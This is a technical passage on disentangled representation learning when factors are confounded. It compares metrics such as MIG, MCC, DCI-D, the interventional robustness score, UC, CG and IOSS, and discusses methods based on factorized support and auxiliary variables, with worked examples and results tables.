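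Fairness, their third reason, can mean either that a decision doesn't use a factor as an input or that it is independent of that factor. Suppose an employer may consider foot length but not height. With separate factors, the employer can leave height out, which meets the first demand, but the decisions will still be correlated with height because taller people have longer feet on average. Träuble and colleagues' unfairness score measures the second demand, and it occasionally reached zero with training on pairs. No accurate prediction of foot length could score zero among people whose height and foot length are correlated, so the zeros presumably refer to test pictures in which the two factors vary independently. An employer who needs decisions that are independent of height in the actual population would do better with the mixture G1 − 0.5·G2, which is foot length relative to the length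 expected for a person's height.

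## Measuring whether confounded factors are kept apart

In the two-factor example, height (G2) is correlated with foot length (G1), but lengthening someone's feet does not change their height. It does change their height relative to foot length, G2 − 0.5·G1, even though that quantity is statistically independent of foot length. A score for how well a model separates the factors should therefore be higher for a latent variable equal to G2 than for one equal to G2 − 0.5·G1, but some common scores are higher for the second.

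### Scores that measure association

*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, sorts the older disentanglement scores into three families. Information-based scores estimate how much information each latent variable contains about each factor. Predictor-based scores train a model to predict the factors from the latent variables and check which ones it relies on. Intervention-based scores compare subsets of the data in which one or more factors are constant. The term "intervention-based" is misleading for confounded data, because choosing people with equally long feet is selection rather than intervention.

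Suppose a model has recovered the factors perfectly, so that Z1 = G1 and Z2 = G2. Z2 still contains 0.14 nats of information about G1, because the two factors share that much. The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two latent variables with the most information about a factor and divides the difference between those two amounts of information by the factor's entropy. Continuous variables need binning first, and if we record only whether each variable is above or below its average, the perfect representation scores 0.92 instead of 1. At a correlation of 0.95, it scores 0.47.

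Another score, by Ridgeway and Mozer, rewards a latent variable for having information about only one factor. With the same bins and a correlation of 0.95, G2 scores 0.72. The mixture G2 − 0.95·G1, which is independent of G1 at that correlation, scores 1.

*Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) argues that MIG overstates disentanglement because some of the information it attributes to one latent variable is also present in the others. The paper argues that this overlap should count as entanglement. That is reasonable for independent factors, but some overlap is unavoidable when factors are confounded, because height contains information about foot length regardless of the model.

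Correlation-based scores have the opposite fault. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) searched for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 and found 62, of which 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC pairs each factor with one latent variable and averages the strength of the correlations. An encoder that outputs the mixtures Z1 = G1 + 0.5·G2 and Z2 = 0.5·G1 + G2 has an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.94 when their correlation is 0.5 and 0.99 when it is 0.95. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of an entangled encoder can approach 1 in this way. Correlation between the factors does not raise the MCC of every mixture. For the sum and difference of the factors, which a VAE tends to learn, the MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.57 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.95.

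For correlated factors they recommend R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the latent variables explains. But latent variables that encode the sum and difference of two factors also give an R² of 1, because a regression can recover each factor from them. R² therefore measures whether the latent variables retain the information about the factors, but not whether they separate the factors.

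An average over all factors can also be high when one pair is badly mixed. A latent variable's DCI-D score is 1 minus the entropy of the shares of its importance that go to each factor, using logarithms to base K, the number of factors. Suppose eight of ten factors each have their own latent variable, while the other two are mixed equally in the remaining two variables. Each mixed variable scores 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70, but the average over all ten is 0.94. Träuble and colleagues' pairwise entanglement score avoids this problem because it is computed only for the correlated pair.

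### The interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues' score measures how far a latent variable moves when someone changes the factors it is not supposed to represent. For a latent variable Z that is supposed to represent G2, the calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a height g2 and a foot length g1. The post-interventional disagreement is the distance between E[Z | do(G2 = g2)] and E[Z | do(G1 = g1, G2 = g2)].
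2. Find the foot length that makes this distance largest, keeping g2 fixed.
3. Average these worst cases over g2, using the frequencies of g2 in the data.
4. Divide by the largest distance between Z and its overall mean when all the factors may vary, and subtract the result from 1.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) is 1 if changing foot length while holding height fixed never changes Z. If nobody knows which factor Z represents, one calculates the score for each factor and keeps the highest.

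Normal variables have no largest value, so this example limits both factors to the range −3 to 3. For the mixture Z = G2 − 0.5·G1, setting G2 = g2 gives Z a mean of g2, and then setting G1 to 3 or −3 moves Z 1.5 away from that mean. The largest distance from the overall mean is 4.5, at G1 = −3 and G2 = 3, so the IRS is 1 − 1.5/4.5 = 0.67.

| Latent variable Z | Information about G1 (nats) | E[Z given G1 = 2] | E[Z given do(G1 = 2)] | IRS |
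|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| G2 − 0.5·G1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| G1 + G2 | 0.69 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |

The overall mean of each variable is 0. Selecting people with G1 = 2 changes the mean of G2, while the mean of the mixture in the second row stays at 0. Setting G1 to 2 instead changes the mean of the mixture and leaves the mean of G2 at 0.

Suter and colleagues chose the worst case because averages can hide rare but large effects. One latent variable in a DIP-VAE ranked in the top 18 percent for feature importance, which DCI-D is based on, and in the top third for mutual information, but in the bottom 4 percent for robustness. It varied mainly with an object's size, but changing the position or orientation could shift it considerably.

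The scores also ranked whole models differently. Of five VAEs, β-TCVAE had the highest IRS (0.72) and the lowest feature-importance score (0.16). This is partly because it used only a few of its latent variables, and the scores treat unused ones differently when averaging.

A representation can have a high IRS and still be incomplete. For example, if every latent variable equals G1, all of them are perfectly robust, but the representation omits height. A constant latent variable has no score, because step 4 would divide by zero.

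### Estimating the score without observing the confounder

We cannot change people's foot length in a finished collection of photographs, so the means in step 1 have to come from passive data. Suter and colleagues estimate them with their adjustment formula, which in practice weights the pictures. A picture with the chosen factor values gets a weight inversely proportional to how common those values are among pictures with the same remaining factors.

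If we divide 600 people at the average foot length and the average height, and the correlation between the two is 0.5, about 200 have long feet and are tall, 100 have long feet and are short, 100 have short feet and are tall, and 200 have short feet and are short. Two thirds of the long-footed people are tall. To estimate the effect of do(long feet) without using C, we weight each of the 200 tall long-footed people by 1/400 and each of the 100 short ones by 1/200. The weighted share of tall people is then one half, as in the whole group.

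C can be left out because it affects the picture only through the factors. Foot length is associated with the picture partly because C influences height, which shows in the picture. Comparing people of equal height removes C's influence, but only under certain conditions.

Every factor that C influences needs a label. Suppose there is an unlabelled third factor, G3 = C + N3, such as hand length, and a latent variable equal to it. Setting G1 to 2 would leave the latent variable's mean at 0. Without adjustment, the estimate of that mean is 1, and adjusting for height reduces it only to 0.67, because foot length still contains information about C that height does not.

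The labels also have to be precise. Suter and colleagues divide continuous factors into bins. In the example with two bins, tall people with long feet average 1.27 above the mean height, while tall people with short feet average 0.85. A latent variable equal to G2 would therefore seem to react to foot length even among "tall" people. Finer bins reduce this error but leave fewer pictures in each bin.

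Finally, positivity has to hold, since no weight can make up for a combination that never occurs. Step 2 of the estimation procedure searches only the nuisance values that occur with g2 in the data. If the combinations that would reveal a mixture are missing, the score is too high.

Suter and colleagues' own comparison of models did not test any of this, because they used a standard dataset in which every combination of factors occurs exactly once, so there was no confounding to correct.

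### Unconfoundedness and counterfactual generativeness

Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, tested the extreme case. They made 432 pictures in which all cylinders were red, all cones green and all cubes blue. Four kinds of VAE had an IRS of 0.99, although changing a latent variable in the trained β-VAE changed shape and colour together. The β-VAE reached that score after only ten passes through the data, when its reconstructions were still poor. The scores were probably high because colour never varies among pictures with the same shape, so even a latent variable that mixes the two looks robust.

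Reddy and colleagues propose two other scores. To compute one of them, unconfoundedness (UC), they use the IRS to assign a fixed number of latent variables to each factor. For every pair of factors, they then divide the number of latent variables the factors share by the number assigned to at least one of the two. If one factor has variables 1, 2 and 3 and another has 2, 3 and 6, the overlap is 2/4. UC is 1 minus the average overlap. On the cylinders, cones and cubes, UC was 0 for all four models because shape and colour had the same latent variable.

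UC depends only on which latent variables are assigned to which factors, not on what those variables contain. In the two-factor example, a model with latent variables G1 and G2 − 0.5·G1 scores 1, because the first is more robust for foot length and the second for height. If each factor is assigned one of ten meaningless latent variables at random, two factors share a variable a tenth of the time, so the expected UC is still 0.90.

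Counterfactual generativeness (CG) also tests the decoder. Researchers change the latent variables assigned to a factor, such as an object's shape, generate a new picture, and measure how much a separately trained classifier's probability for the original shape changes. They then restore these variables, change all the others and measure again. Ideally, the first change is 1 and the second is 0. CG is the absolute difference between the two, averaged over pictures and factors. A decoder that ignores its latent variables scores 0. But because the absolute difference ignores the sign, a model would also score 1 if the assigned variables had no effect on the shape and all the others together controlled it completely.

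Neither score needs labels for the confounder. UC needs labels for the factors to make the assignment, and CG also needs enough of them to train the classifier.

### CANDLE and the scores of trained models

The same researchers made a dataset called CANDLE, with 12,546 pictures of a computer-generated object against a photographed scene. The factors are the object's shape, size, colour and rotation, the scene, and the position of an added lamp. Reddy and colleagues count three things as confounding. First, they left out combinations that would look wrong, such as large objects in a hall, small objects in a garage and yellow objects on a bridge. Second, the lamp interacts with the photograph's unlabelled natural light. Third, depth confounds an object's location and size, because a large object far away can take up as much of the picture as a small one nearby.

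Leaving out combinations, like cancelling the orders for blue rings, is closer to selection than to a common cause. It also violates positivity, because at least 42 percent of the 21,600 combinations that the listed values allow never appear. The light and the object's distance affect how the picture looks, but that alone does not make two factors correlated.

With five latent variables assigned to each factor, four VAEs trained without labels had a UC of 0.11 to 0.13 and a CG of 0.21 to 0.26. Three of them had an IRS above 0.8. Labeling a tenth of the images raised FactorVAE's UC from 0.13 to 0.24. Adding a penalty for poor reconstruction around the object raised it to 0.27, with a CG of 0.28. Confounding cannot fully explain these low scores, because the models often left the small object out of their reconstructions.

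A comparison on dSprites is more informative because Reddy and colleagues trained the same models on the full dataset and on a confounded subset. In the subset, squares were small and at the top left, ellipses were medium-sized and in the middle, and hearts were large and at the bottom right. Each shape also had its own third of the possible orientations. The table gives the scores with one latent variable assigned to each factor, first for the full dataset and then for the subset.

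| Model | UC | CG | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.63 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.90 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.12 → 0.51 |
| FactorVAE | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.44 → 0.57 |

UC fell for every model, while the IRS rose for three of the four, as expected if missing combinations inflate it. The drop in UC varies widely between models, but there is only one figure per model and no spread across random seeds, so the ranking of the methods is not very reliable. dSprites has five factors and therefore ten pairs, so a model gets a UC of 0.90 when exactly one pair shares a latent variable.

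Researchers still use these scores. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) applies IRS and UC to CANDLE. The stated reason is that the usual causal discovery measures count correctly recovered arrows between factors, and factors that are only confounded have none.

### Newer scores for dependent factors

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, also use mutual information but make a different comparison. They ask whether a latent variable contains any information about the other factors beyond what its own factor already provides. Z2 = G2 does not, because once we know someone's height, Z2 adds nothing about their foot length. G2 − 0.5·G1 does, because we can calculate foot length exactly from this variable and height.

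Two scores, minimality and sufficiency, measure whether a representation keeps confounded factors apart. Minimality is the share of a latent variable's information that concerns its own factor, I(Z; G)/I(Z; X). Sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the latent variable contains, I(G; Z)/I(G; X). With the above-or-below-average bins, a latent variable equal to G2 has a minimality of 1 at any correlation, while one equal to G2 − 0.5·G1 has a minimality of 0.35 in the two-factor example. Both scores need labels for the factors but not for C. They have to be used together, because a model that encodes foot length twice and omits height has a minimality of 1 but a sufficiency of only 0.54.

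To compare scores, Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets and evaluated them with various correlations between the factors. Minimality consistently ranked the encoders much as the IRS did, but most older scores had a weak or negative relation to it. The two scores agree partly by construction, since both are highest when one factor alone determines the latent variable.

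When the encoder stays the same and the factors become more correlated, Almudévar and Ortega want the score to rise, whereas Joshi and colleagues want it to stay the same. The reason for wanting a rise is that height alone then predicts more of a variable that mixes foot length with height. For example, if G1 is foot length and G2 is height, the minimality of 0.5·G1 + G2 rises from 0.40 to 0.79 as the correlation goes from 0 to 0.95. Almudévar and Ortega's view suits prediction within one population. Joshi and colleagues' view seems better for judging whether confounded factors are separate, because lengthening someone's feet by one unit changes this variable by 0.5 at any correlation. Its IRS also stays at 0.67, provided that all combinations of the factors remain possible.

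Joshi and colleagues also built trivial and redundant representations to test which metrics would wrongly score them highly. A representation that kept only one of ten factors still had an MCC of 1, because MCC counts only the factors that are matched to a latent variable. Pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 when there was one latent variable per factor and half as many latent variables as samples. This is a serious concern for probes on large networks with thousands of coordinates. For an encoder that mixed all the factors, redundancy raised DCI-D from about 0.42 with 1.5 latent variables per factor to about 0.80 with ten. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports a similar case, in which a constructed representation called "duplicate" fails the paper's own criterion for separation but has a perfect score on both MIG and DCI-D.

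T-MEX, a 2025 score based on conditional independence tests, did not solve these problems either. Joshi and colleagues rate it only partly robust to correlated factors and noise, and unreliable when factors are missing or the representation has more latent variables than factors. They advise also running every score on a random encoder of the same size, to see how high the score is when there is nothing to measure.

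## Ignoring the confounder when all combinations of factors are possible

A confounder makes some combinations of factor values more common than others, but it need not make any impossible. For example, cows stand on grass much more often than on sand, but they can walk onto a beach. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) propose ignoring how often combinations occur and considering only which ones can occur. Wang and Jordan (2022) arrived at the same idea independently in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, starting from the causal definition of disentanglement.

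Both rely on factorized support, which means that

supp(G1, …, GK) = supp(G1) × … × supp(GK).

In words, the factors can take together any values they can take individually. Independent factors always have factorized support, but correlated factors can have it too. If they do, a method might recover them without observing or inferring the confounder. (Wang and Jordan infer it elsewhere in their paper, for labelled data.) The method would only have to find latent variables whose values can occur in every combination.

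### From positivity to factorized support

Under Suter and colleagues' definition, setting one latent variable should not change the distribution of the others. This cannot be tested directly with passive data when C is unobserved, so Wang and Jordan look for a consequence of the definition that is observable in such data.

They assume positivity. For two factors, factorized support then follows in four steps.

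1. Take any possible value g1 of G1 and any possible value g2 of G2.
2. By positivity, both values remain possible at every value of C.
3. Given C, the factors are independent, so the pair (g1, g2) is also possible at every value of C.
4. Averaging over C leaves the pair with a non-zero probability.

Wang and Jordan's proof compares selecting the cases where G1 = g1 with intervening to set G1 to g1. Under positivity, every value of C remains possible among the selected cases, so G2 can take exactly the same values there as it can after the intervention. In the two-factor example, selection and intervention gave different means for G2, but they give the same support.

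Positivity is a stronger condition than the conclusion needs. The printer's catalogue has no blue rings because the soft resin used for rings comes only in red. Suppose the workshop prints one object in a thousand in a third resin, which suits both shapes and comes in both colours. Blue rings now appear and the support is factorized, even though positivity still fails for the soft resin.

The theorem also holds in only one direction. If latent variables lack factorized support, either they are not disentangled or positivity fails. Wang and Jordan give the example of animal photographs in which "rabbit" never occurs with "sea". They count these two features as entangled because being a rabbit limits the possible backgrounds. But an editor could put the rabbit in the sea without changing the rabbit, so one could equally treat animal and background as separate factors and attribute the missing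 combination to a failure of positivity. Conversely, factorized support does not rule out a causal link. If foot length caused height through G2 = G1/2 + M, with M normal, every pair of values would still be possible.

Enforcing factorized support can do harm where positivity fails. Without the third resin, the catalogue contains only red rings, red cubes and blue cubes. If two latent variables have factorized support, the number of combinations is the product of the number of values each can take, and three can only be factored as 3 × 1. To tell all three kinds apart, the encoder would have to put them into one latent variable and keep the other constant, which merges shape and colour. Painting finished objects at random would supply the missing blue rings. Ahuja and colleagues have since studied supports under interventions of this kind.

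### Measuring the distance from factorized support

Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures how far a representation is from factorized support. It first rescales each latent variable to run from 0 to 1. It then compares the joint support with the set of all combinations of individually possible values, using the Hausdorff distance:

IOSS = max over all combinations u of [ min over all z in the joint support of ‖u − z‖ ].

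This is the distance from the most isolated combination to the nearest one that can occur. It is 0 if the support is factorized. The score needs no labels for the factors or the confounder, but every latent variable must have a bounded range and must not be constant.

For a sample of pictures, Wang and Jordan draw random points from the unit cube, find the squared distance from each point to the nearest picture's latent values, and take the largest of these distances. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum limits the influence of outliers. Covering the cube takes more computation as the number of latent variables grows. They drew 1,000 random points per picture in their illustrations with three features, and the same rule would require ten billion for ten latent variables.

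The normal factors of the two-factor example have no bounds, so take two factors between 0 and 1 with the density

p(g1, g2) = 1 + 0.9·(2g1 − 1)(2g2 − 1).

Each factor is uniform on its own, and the two have a correlation of 0.3. The density at (1, 1) is 19 times the density at (1, 0), but every combination has positive density. The support is therefore the whole unit square, and the true factors have an IOSS of 0.

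Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives Z1 = (G1 + G2)/√2 and Z2 = (G2 − G1)/√2. These variables are uncorrelated because the factors have equal variances, but their support is a diamond. When Z1 is at its maximum, both factors equal 1, so Z2 must be 0. When the factors sum to 1, Z2 can take any value in its range. At the corner of the bounding square where Z1 and Z2 are both at their maximum, the factors would have to sum to 2 and differ by 1, so G1 would be 0.5 and G2 would be 1.5, which is 0.5 outside the unit square. Rotation preserves distances, so the Hausdorff distance between the diamond and its bounding square is also 0.5. Dividing by the square's side length, √2, gives an IOSS of 0.35.

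For a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the distance before rescaling is ½·sin 2θ. It is zero only at 0 degrees, where the rotation changes nothing, and at 90 degrees, where it swaps the factors and reverses one of them. The mixture from earlier sections that looks half disentangled also has a positive score.

| Latent variables | Distance before rescaling | IOSS |
|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | 0 | 0 |
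| Rotation by 10° | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Rotation by 45° | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| G1 and G2 − 0.5·G1 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

These numbers do not depend on the correlation, as long as every combination remains possible.

Wang and Jordan tested the IOSS on subsets of standard image datasets in which the factors had correlations above 0.8. They made entangled versions by adding a random cubic polynomial of all the factors to each factor. The IOSS was lower for the true factors than for the entangled versions in 98 percent of comparisons on dSprites and 89 percent on a dataset of car images. Total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, was lower for the true factors in only 16 percent of comparisons on dSprites and 9 percent on the car images. The results were closer on MPI3D, at nearly 100 percent for the IOSS and 86 percent for total correlation. However, a random polynomial usually distorts the outer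 edge of the support, so this test consists mostly of mixtures that the IOSS can detect.

### The conditions of the identifiability theorem

A score of 0 is useful for learning only if no mixture also scores 0. Under Wang and Jordan's identifiability theorem, two representations of the same data, Z = f(X) and Z′ = f′(X), each with d latent variables, are the same up to the order of the variables and a continuous invertible function of each, provided four conditions hold.

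1. Both supports are boxes. Each latent variable takes all values in a closed, bounded interval, and every combination is possible.
2. The functions f and f′ are differentiable, and Z = h(Z′) for some differentiable, invertible h. Whether the derivative of h_i with respect to Z′_j is zero must not change with the values of the other variables anywhere in the support.
3. Each h_j is an invertible function of each Z′_k, for all values of the other variables within the support.
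4. For each i, there is an open set of values of the other variables for which the limits on one variable h_l exclude some value of Z′_i that the limits on all the other h_j allow.

The proof relies on the edges of the box. A continuous invertible function of one variable maps the ends of an interval to the ends of another interval. If Z1 also depended on a second variable, the ends of its range would shift with that variable, and the support would no longer be a box. The second condition ensures that any such mixing shows at the edges, and the fourth ensures that each edge imposes a restriction.

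Taken literally, the third condition conflicts with the conclusion, because if Z1 is a function of Z′_1 only, it cannot also be an invertible function of Z′_2. The condition presumably applies only to the variables that h_j depends on. Wang and Jordan thank five researchers for finding a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

### Mixtures that leave the support unchanged

The result relies heavily on the second condition, but one cannot check it on data, because h relates the learned variables to the unknown factors. The condition excludes, for example, a map that rotates each point of the unit square within 0.5 of the centre by an angle of 90°·(1 − 4r²)², where r is the point's distance from the centre, and leaves all other points where they are. This map is invertible and differentiable, and it takes the square onto itself with every edge fixed, so the IOSS is 0.

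Near the centre, the swirl almost swaps the factors. Raising G1 from 0.5 to 0.6 while G2 stays at 0.5 moves the latent variables (Z1, Z2) from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.51, 0.60), so most of the change is in Z2 instead of Z1. Near the edges, raising G1 changes only Z1. Z2 therefore depends on G1 in some parts of the square but not in others, which violates the second condition.

Darmois's construction has the same effect as the swirl and may seem less contrived. It pairs foot length with the height percentile among people with equally long feet. With the density above, a person of middling height (G2 = 0.5) is at the 68th percentile if their foot length (G1) is 0.1 and at the 32nd if it is 0.9. The percentile runs from 0 to 100 at every foot length, so the support is again a full rectangle. At the two extremes of height, the percentile does not depend on foot length, so the mixing cannot be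 detected from the edges.

Unbounded factors violate the first condition. In the two-factor example, every pair of values is possible for the true factors, for their sum and difference, and for every other invertible linear mixture, so all of them have factorized support. One can still compute the score from a finite sample by rescaling to the observed minimum and maximum, but the result is misleading. A large normal sample roughly fills an ellipse. For the true factors, the ellipse is tilted and leaves two corners of its bounding square empty, while for the standardised sum and difference it is a circle. As the sample grows, the score without squaring tends to 0.35 for the true factors and 0.21 for the sum and difference. Minimising the score would therefore favour the mixture, as an independent prior does.

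Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier unsupervised ones, depends on the biases of the encoder and decoder to recover the factors.

### Training on pairs of latent variables

Roth and colleagues turned factorized support into a training criterion. At each step, the encoder computes the latent variables for a batch of pictures. To estimate which combinations should be possible, the method takes the value of one latent variable from one picture and the value of another from a second picture, in every possible way. It then measures how far each of these combinations is from the nearest pair of values in an actual picture. The criterion adds up the largest such distance for each pair of latent variables:

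d(Z) = Σ over i < j of max over (a, b) of min over n of ‖(a, b) − (z_i^n, z_j^n)‖.

Here a is any value of Z_i in the batch, b is any value of Z_j, and n numbers the pictures.

Using pairs keeps the calculation small. With ten latent variables and a batch of 64 pictures, there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, full combinations. Each of the 45 pairs of latent variables has only 4,096 combinations, and the method uses 25 of the pairs by default. Roth and colleagues also argue that no realistic data set could contain every combination of many factors, but it may well contain the combinations of any two. In a test with three correlated pairs of factors, the pairwise criterion led to a DCI-D of 48.0 out of 100, compared with 40.9 for sampling 800,000 full combinations at a time. With one correlated pair, the two approaches were about equal.

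The encoder could reduce d(Z) to zero by giving every picture the same latent values. The training loss therefore includes the reconstruction error, which would then be high:

loss = γ·d(Z) + reconstruction error + β·KL.

If γ is 0, this loss is that of a β-VAE. If β is 0, only the reconstruction term and the support criterion remain. Unlike the IOSS, d(Z) does not rescale the latent variables, so an encoder can also lower d(Z) by shrinking them. Roth and colleagues tried penalties against this shrinking and found no consistent benefit.

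### Results on correlated training data

They trained more than 20,000 small VAEs on Shapes3D, MPI3D and dSprites, using Träuble and colleagues' selection rule to correlate one, two or three pairs of factors. They also introduced a "shared confounder", one visible factor that they correlated with all the others. This was wall colour in Shapes3D and horizontal position in MPI3D and dSprites. The table gives median DCI-D scores on test pictures with uncorrelated factors.

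| Training data | β-VAE | Support criterion alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, no correlation | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D, one pair (σ = 0.1) | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Shapes3D, three pairs (σ = 0.1) | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Shapes3D, shared factor (σ = 0.2) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| MPI3D, no correlation | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D, three pairs (σ = 0.1) | 11.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| MPI3D, shared factor (σ = 0.2) | 11.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
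| dSprites, no correlation | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
| dSprites, shared factor (σ = 0.2) | 11.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 |

The last two columns agree for MPI3D because the best value of β there was 0.

Adding the criterion raised the β-VAE's score in every row. With the shared factor, the score rose from 38.0 to 63.5 on Shapes3D but only from 11.8 to 16.1 on MPI3D. The gain on Shapes3D was smaller, from 46.8 to 59.7, when the shared factor was the object's shape instead of the wall colour.

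Even with the criterion, models trained on correlated data score lower than models trained on uncorrelated data. With three correlated pairs on Shapes3D, the β-VAE loses 48 percent of its uncorrelated score without the criterion and 47 percent with it. With the shared factor on MPI3D, it loses 54 percent without the criterion and 51 percent with it. The criterion makes a clear difference only for the shared factor on Shapes3D, where it reduces the loss from 46 to 30 percent. In most of these comparisons, the criterion improves disentanglement in general but does little to reduce the loss caused by correlation.

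The shared factor also differs from the confounder C in the two-factor example, because wall colour is visible in every picture and the model is supposed to represent it. These experiments therefore do not test a hidden common cause that the representation should leave out, although the other factors become correlated through the shared one.

Roth and colleagues also found that better disentanglement helped decision trees predict the factors from the latent variables. On uncorrelated data, adding the criterion improved accuracy by 4 percent when labels were plentiful and by up to 45 percent when they were scarce. Models with a smaller d(Z) on the training data also tended to be better disentangled on the test data. This could help researchers choose between models when they have no labels, but the relation was weaker when the training correlations were strong.

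### Combinations that are possible but never seen

Roth and colleagues' training data have factorized support in theory, because the selection rule gives every combination a positive probability. But with factors scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the density at opposite extremes is only exp(−1/(2·0.1²)) = exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², times the density at matching values. Training used 300,000 batches of 64 pictures, or 19.2 million pictures. The chance that any of them combined the opposite extremes of a correlated pair was below one in a hundred trillion.

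The criterion depends on the support within a batch. In most batches of 64 at σ = 0.1, two finely graded factors stay within about 0.3 of each other. Even if the sampled points filled that band completely, the empty corners of the square would be 0.49 away from it. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns the band into something close to a rectangle, whose bounding box has corners only 0.15 away. The criterion is therefore lower for the mixture than for the true factors. At σ = 0.2 the band is about twice as wide and the distances are nearly equal, at 0.28 for the true factors and 0.30 for the mixture. The criterion clearly favours the true factors only when the correlation is weaker still. Larger batches would not help much, because reversing the order at σ = 0.1 would take at least hundreds of millions of pictures.

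This calculation assumes that the latent variables keep the factors' scale, which an encoder does not have to do. Still, it may explain why scores fall so far with three correlated pairs. It is also compatible with the improvement from 37.1 to 47.9. The six factors in Shapes3D form fifteen pairs, and only three were correlated in that experiment. For the other twelve, every combination is common, and the criterion can keep those factors apart. DCI-D is an average, so it does not show how much of the improvement concerns the correlated pairs.

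### Recombining latent variables between pictures

Jung and colleagues' 2025 method also relies on factorized support, but its training criterion is the realism of the recombined pictures rather than the distance between latent values. They prove that exchanging latent values between two pictures is enough. If every such exchange gives a possible combination, one can build any combination by taking one more value from a new picture each time. They don't guarantee that the resulting latent variables are the true factors.

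The method's scores on Shapes3D hardly fell when Jung and colleagues introduced correlations. The mean DCI-D (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.837 for uncorrelated factors, over ten random seeds. For one, two and three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1, the means were 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801, over three seeds each. These drops are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.105 between the uncorrelated runs. Roth and colleagues' best β-VAE scored higher without correlation (91.2 out of 100) but much lower with three correlated pairs (47.9).

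There are two reasons for caution. Jung and colleagues say that they generated their correlated data as Roth and colleagues did, but not whether they also used uncorrelated test pictures. If the test pictures had the same correlations as the training pictures, the scores would contain almost no information about unusual combinations. They also describe the setting as "0.1 correlation", although σ = 0.1 in Roth and colleagues' formula produces a very strong correlation. If Jung and colleagues used a correlation of 0.1, a small drop would be unsurprising.

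It is also unclear why the method would work at σ = 0.1. A separate diffusion model rates how realistic the recombined pictures are, and Jung and colleagues train it on the same data set as the encoder. If size and viewing angle are strongly correlated in those data, exchanging size alone will often produce a picture unlike any in the training set. If the diffusion model gave such pictures low ratings, this would push the encoder to exchange size and angle together, and so to mix them. The method can avoid this only if the diffusion model gives high ratings to combinations that were absent from its training data. Jung and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models can generalise in this way, but Gaudi and colleagues' models mostly failed to do so when some combinations were missing from training.

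## Conditioning on an observed common cause

Sometimes the common cause is on record. A collection of photographs of people may list each person's age and sex. If these explain the whole correlation between foot length and height, the two factors are independent among people of the same age and sex. A model can then look for latent variables that are independent within each group, even if they are correlated in the collection as a whole. Researchers call the recorded variable u an auxiliary variable, and they assume that

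p(g1, …, gK | u) = p(g1 | u) × … × p(gK | u).

In a disentangled causal process, the confounder C always satisfies this equation. Other candidates for u include a class label, the time of a measurement, and the place where someone took the picture.

### C-Disentanglement

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, use this assumption to deal with confounders. Their example is a collection of fruit pictures with colour, shape and size as factors. Apples are usually red and round, so colour and shape are correlated across the collection. Among apples alone, however, the colour provides no information about the shape. The type of fruit is a confounder, and so is the place of origin. Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

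- The labels contain no information about the confounders. The model then requires independence in the whole collection, which the true factors violate.
- The labels contain some of the confounders. Liu and colleagues argue informally that this loosens the requirement and makes it more likely that the model finds the true factors.
- The labels contain all the confounders. They claim that the true factors can then be identified.

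Their argument for the third case starts from the standard adjustment formula,

P(Z2 | do(Z1 = z1)) = Σ_c P(Z2 | Z1 = z1, C = c) P(C = c).

In the two-factor example, the mean of G2 given C = c is c, whatever the value of G1. Averaging over C gives 0, which equals E[G2 | do(G1 = 2)]. Liu and colleagues accept a representation if, according to this formula, setting the other latent variables never changes the distribution of each latent variable.

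cdVAE is a VAE with a mixture of normal distributions, one for each group. For each picture, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for every latent variable in every group. Another part of the network estimates how strongly the picture belongs to each group, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from the weighted sum of the groups' latent values. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the error in predicting the label and a Kullback–Leibler term for each group. An ordinary VAE pulls all pictures towards a single normal distribution with mean 0, while cdVAE lets the mean differ between groups and only pushes the variance towards 1.

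The published algorithm does not quite enforce independence within groups. Its Kullback–Leibler term depends only on the encoder's variances, so it does not restrict how the means vary across pictures. The encoder's noise is independent across latent variables, as in an ordinary VAE, but two latent variables can still be correlated across pictures.

In the experiments, cdVAE did better than the alternatives. The table gives results on CANDLE, where higher UC and CG and lower IOSS are better.

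| Method | UC | CG | IOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Wang and Jordan's method | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Conditional VAE with labels | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| cdVAE | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

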